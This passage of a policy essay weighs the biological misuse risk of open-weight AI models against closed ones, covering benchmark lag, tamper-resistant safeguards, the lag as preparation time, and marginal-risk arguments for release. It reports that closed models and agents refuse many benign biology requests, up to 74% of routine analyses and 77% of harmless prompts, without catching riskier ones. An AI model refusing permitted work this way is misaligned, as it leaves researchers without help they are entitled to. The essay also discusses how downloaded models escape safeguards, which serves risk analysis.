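But those degrees also count against the premise. If so many people already have the skills and biological attacks are still very rare, lack of ability can't be the main reason. Most people don't want to carry one out. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a LessWrong post written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, similarly points out that people have publicly described plenty of cheap ways to do great damage without biology, and that terrorists have hardly used them.

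The post agrees that there are few potential attackers but argues that a few attempts would be enough, because one success could kill millions. Publicity about AI and biological weapons might also increase the number of potential attackers. The premise only has to hold for "some people", and it probably does, but how many is very uncertain.

### Whether equal scores mean equal help

No trial has compared how much open-weight and closed models help people, so this premise has the least direct evidence. An open-weight model may help less than its score suggests, because developers may have tuned it to do well on public tests and because open-weight models seem further behind on long tasks than on short questions. Most of the published virology scores for open-weight models also leave out the questions with images.

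The largest models are easier to access than their size suggests, because hosting companies run them for a fee. *Asking open models about molecular biology* used one such service for nine research attempts by open-weight and closed models, which cost $4.59 in total. However, the host can see users' requests and could filter them.

A benchmark lag could overstate the gap in misuse risk. An open-weight model may help more than a closed model with the same score, because it refuses less and people can adapt it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the near tie between gpt-oss and o3 on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge as evidence that the gap has narrowed considerably. But gpt-oss did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests, which required more than recognising a right answer, so the near tie is weak evidence that the two models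 would help equally.

### Whether safeguards survive a download

This premise has the strongest evidence, at least for current models. BioTIER found that many unmodified open-weight models answer most hazardous prompts. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that once a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can monitor its use or detect misuse.

The best counterargument is that developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this the biggest advance so far but argues that built-in safeguards mainly delay misuse. No safeguard can stop someone who can afford to train a similar model from scratch, and training keeps getting cheaper. Better hardware cuts the cost by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Including better training methods raises the factor to about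 4.2, though that estimate is much less certain. At these rates, the cost would fall by a factor of 2.7 to 74 over three years.

O'Brien and colleagues' models had about seven billion parameters, and nobody has published measurements of how the protection from filtering training data changes with model size. It might get stronger in the largest models, or it might get weaker, because large models are better at working out missing facts from related ones. Filtering would also have to be nearly universal, since one capable model trained on unfiltered data would be enough for someone looking for help.

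### The lag as time for defenders

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about what a four-month lag means. One interpretation is that it gives society warning and time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which closed models show what will soon be freely available. Her examples of preparation for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses.

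Toner thinks trying to keep an ability out of circulation forever would fail, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once someone has achieved it. The controls would have to become more intrusive as more people became able to build such a model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also recommend adaptation, and note that restricting the spread of AI blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

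In computer security, for example, Anthropic recently gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software, and they used the time to strengthen their defences. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes this as an improvised success that depended on one company's choice. Something similar has begun in biology with OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers of defensive tools access to a closed life-sciences model.

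Four months is short for most of Toner's measures, though. A software company can distribute a fix in days, while a new vaccine or a national screening rule usually takes far longer. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* lists other disadvantages for defenders. An attacker can choose one method and keep trying after failures, but defenders have to prepare for every method and succeed every time. Defenders do have more money, better laboratories and easier access to knowledge.

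The warning period also starts only when someone recognises what a new closed model can do. If testers need two months to find that out, half of a four-month lag is gone. Toner therefore recommends better forecasting and some delay in open releases, but accepts that the time may still be too short.

For some abilities, the time that the lag gives for preparing defences may already have run out. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating a model as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A lag of three to eight months would mean that open-weight models reached that level between October 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI acted as a precaution, not because it had found that the model had helped anyone, so these dates are a rough guide to when defences should have been ready and don't show that a danger has arrived.

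### Whether open models have passed a dangerous level

On the other reading, misuse risk depends on whether open-weight models can already give dangerous help. If they can, how far they trail the best closed model matters little.

The LessWrong post estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic. The author assumes that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID, which killed around 30 million people, by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.3 points or a deadlier pandemic.

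Still, the author declines to campaign against such releases, because open weights also help outside researchers study how to control AI, which the author considers a larger problem. The author is more doubtful about openness for models that could speed up research on new weapons.

Righetti's more detailed model multiplies estimates of how many people have the necessary skills, how many would try, how many would be stopped, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. In the model, AI increases the number of people with the skills and, to some extent, the number who try. Righetti estimates that if AI passed two thresholds, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters gave somewhat lower median estimates, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

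The post's estimate of deaths is about eight times Righetti's because it assumes a far deadlier event, with about 30 million deaths compared with Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million. Righetti's increase in the probability of an attack is larger than the post's, but the 90% range for the probability after that increase runs from 0.15% to 13%. Neither estimate of deaths should therefore be given much weight as a number, and both are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

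Righetti defines the thresholds by what people achieve in trials, not by benchmark scores. For laboratory help, AI would have to raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. For planning, an expert panel would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

Active Site's trial allows a rough comparison with the laboratory threshold. Success on the core tasks was slightly lower with AI, and a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 points worse to 7 points better, so a 10-point gain looks unlikely for mid-2025 models. But the participants were mostly undergraduates working on harmless stand-ins, and today's open-weight models may give better advice than the models they used. It is unknown whether any open-weight model has crossed this threshold.

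There may also be no single threshold for dangerous ability in biology. SecureBio expects it to emerge along a spectrum, because a user still has to obtain materials and do physical work. If so, open-weight models could already have some of this ability and gain the rest later.

### One timeline, two conclusions

Suppose that a score of 60 on some test marks the point where models start to give novices dangerous help, and that scores develop like this:

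| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 50 |
| May | 70 | 60 |
| September | 80 | 70 |

Closed models first scored 50 the previous September, so the lag is four months throughout. The two readings agree in January, because defenders have until May before anyone can download a model that scores 60.

In September, someone who treats the lag as preparation time sees four months to get ready for whatever a model scoring 80 can do. Someone concerned with the dangerous level, a score of 60, sees that open-weight models reached it in May, so the remaining lag protects nobody from a model at that level. If the lag grew to a year, the first person would have eight more months to prepare, but the second would see little improvement. Open-weight models have "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, so nobody can recall the ones already published.

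Who is right depends on what a model scoring 80 lets people do that a model scoring 60 does not. If novices using the weaker model are held back mainly by materials and manual skill, a better model may help them little, and the lag no longer matters much. If the stronger model could help trained biologists do something new, the four-month lag again matters, because it gives time to prepare for this second danger. It therefore makes more sense to estimate how much warning remains for each dangerous ability than to look for a single lag that covers them all.

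### Closed-model safeguards when open models are free

The timeline also supports SecureBio's argument that safeguards on closed models protect little when capable, permissive open-weight models are free. In September, a closed model's safeguards could deny a determined person only the extra help that a model scoring 80 gives over one scoring 70.

Safeguards on closed models do little to stop people who are willing to switch to an open-weight model of similar ability, and switching is easy. The safeguards still matter where closed models have a large lead, as they seem to in rare specialist knowledge. They also give defenders time to prepare before open-weight models catch up, because without them each new ability would be available to everyone on the day of release. And some people with bad intentions will use the popular service they already know, where the developer can notice them.

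SecureBio also wants a national standard that would keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. Developers can't control who gets a copy of published weights, so applying this standard to open-weight models would in practice require them to remove those abilities before release or withhold the weights.

### Marginal risk and small steps

The main argument for releasing a model is that its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, is small. If people can already download several models that are equally good at biology, withholding one more would prevent little harm but deprive legitimate users of it. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines used the same comparison for Inkling. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports the approach but says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with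 what is already available.

A comparison made on release day can also become outdated as people train the model further or find new ways to use it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) gave the US government a related warning that the biological abilities of open models at the time were a poor guide to those of later ones.

More seriously, small steps accumulate. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 and each new one scores three points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but the seventh release scores 61 and passes the dangerous level in the timeline. One careless release also makes it easier for every other developer to justify releasing a model of the same strength. Comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date would show the accumulated change. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would go further, but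 someone would have to decide where to set it.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the strictest checks for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. This saves effort, but it makes the checks depend on a frontier that keeps moving. In September of the timeline, an open-weight model scoring 62 would be 18 points behind the frontier and still above the dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace. A rule based on distance from the frontier would then apply light checks to models that need strict ones.

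### What biologists gain from open models

Most people who ask AI about biology have legitimate reasons, and closed models often refuse them. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave AI agents 61 routine analyses adapted from published research. The agents refused 7% to 74% of them, depending on the model and the software around it. They also refused 1% to 62% of 46 fictional tasks that contained a hidden hazard.

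A model can refuse more requests without catching more of the dangerous ones. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports that in RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the benign requests, up from 33% for the previous version, but was no better at catching the riskier ones. When Turner used AI agents to check the facts in the biosecurity review, which was also benign work, nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner finished the checking by hand.

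When a closed model refuses a question, researchers can use an open-weight model instead. The question that Claude Opus 5.5 refused in *Asking open models about molecular biology* cost five cents to answer with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A laboratory can also keep using the same version of an open-weight model for years, whereas a closed model's filters may change from one week to the next, which matters to anyone using a model in a long series of analyses.

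Developers of closed models could provide some of these benefits by giving verified scientists versions with fewer restrictions. SecureBio favours this for the 149 BioTIER prompts that concern sensitive but useful research. But verification takes time, and students or small laboratories may find it hard to qualify. Such access also wouldn't help researchers who need to keep their data on their own machines or modify the model.
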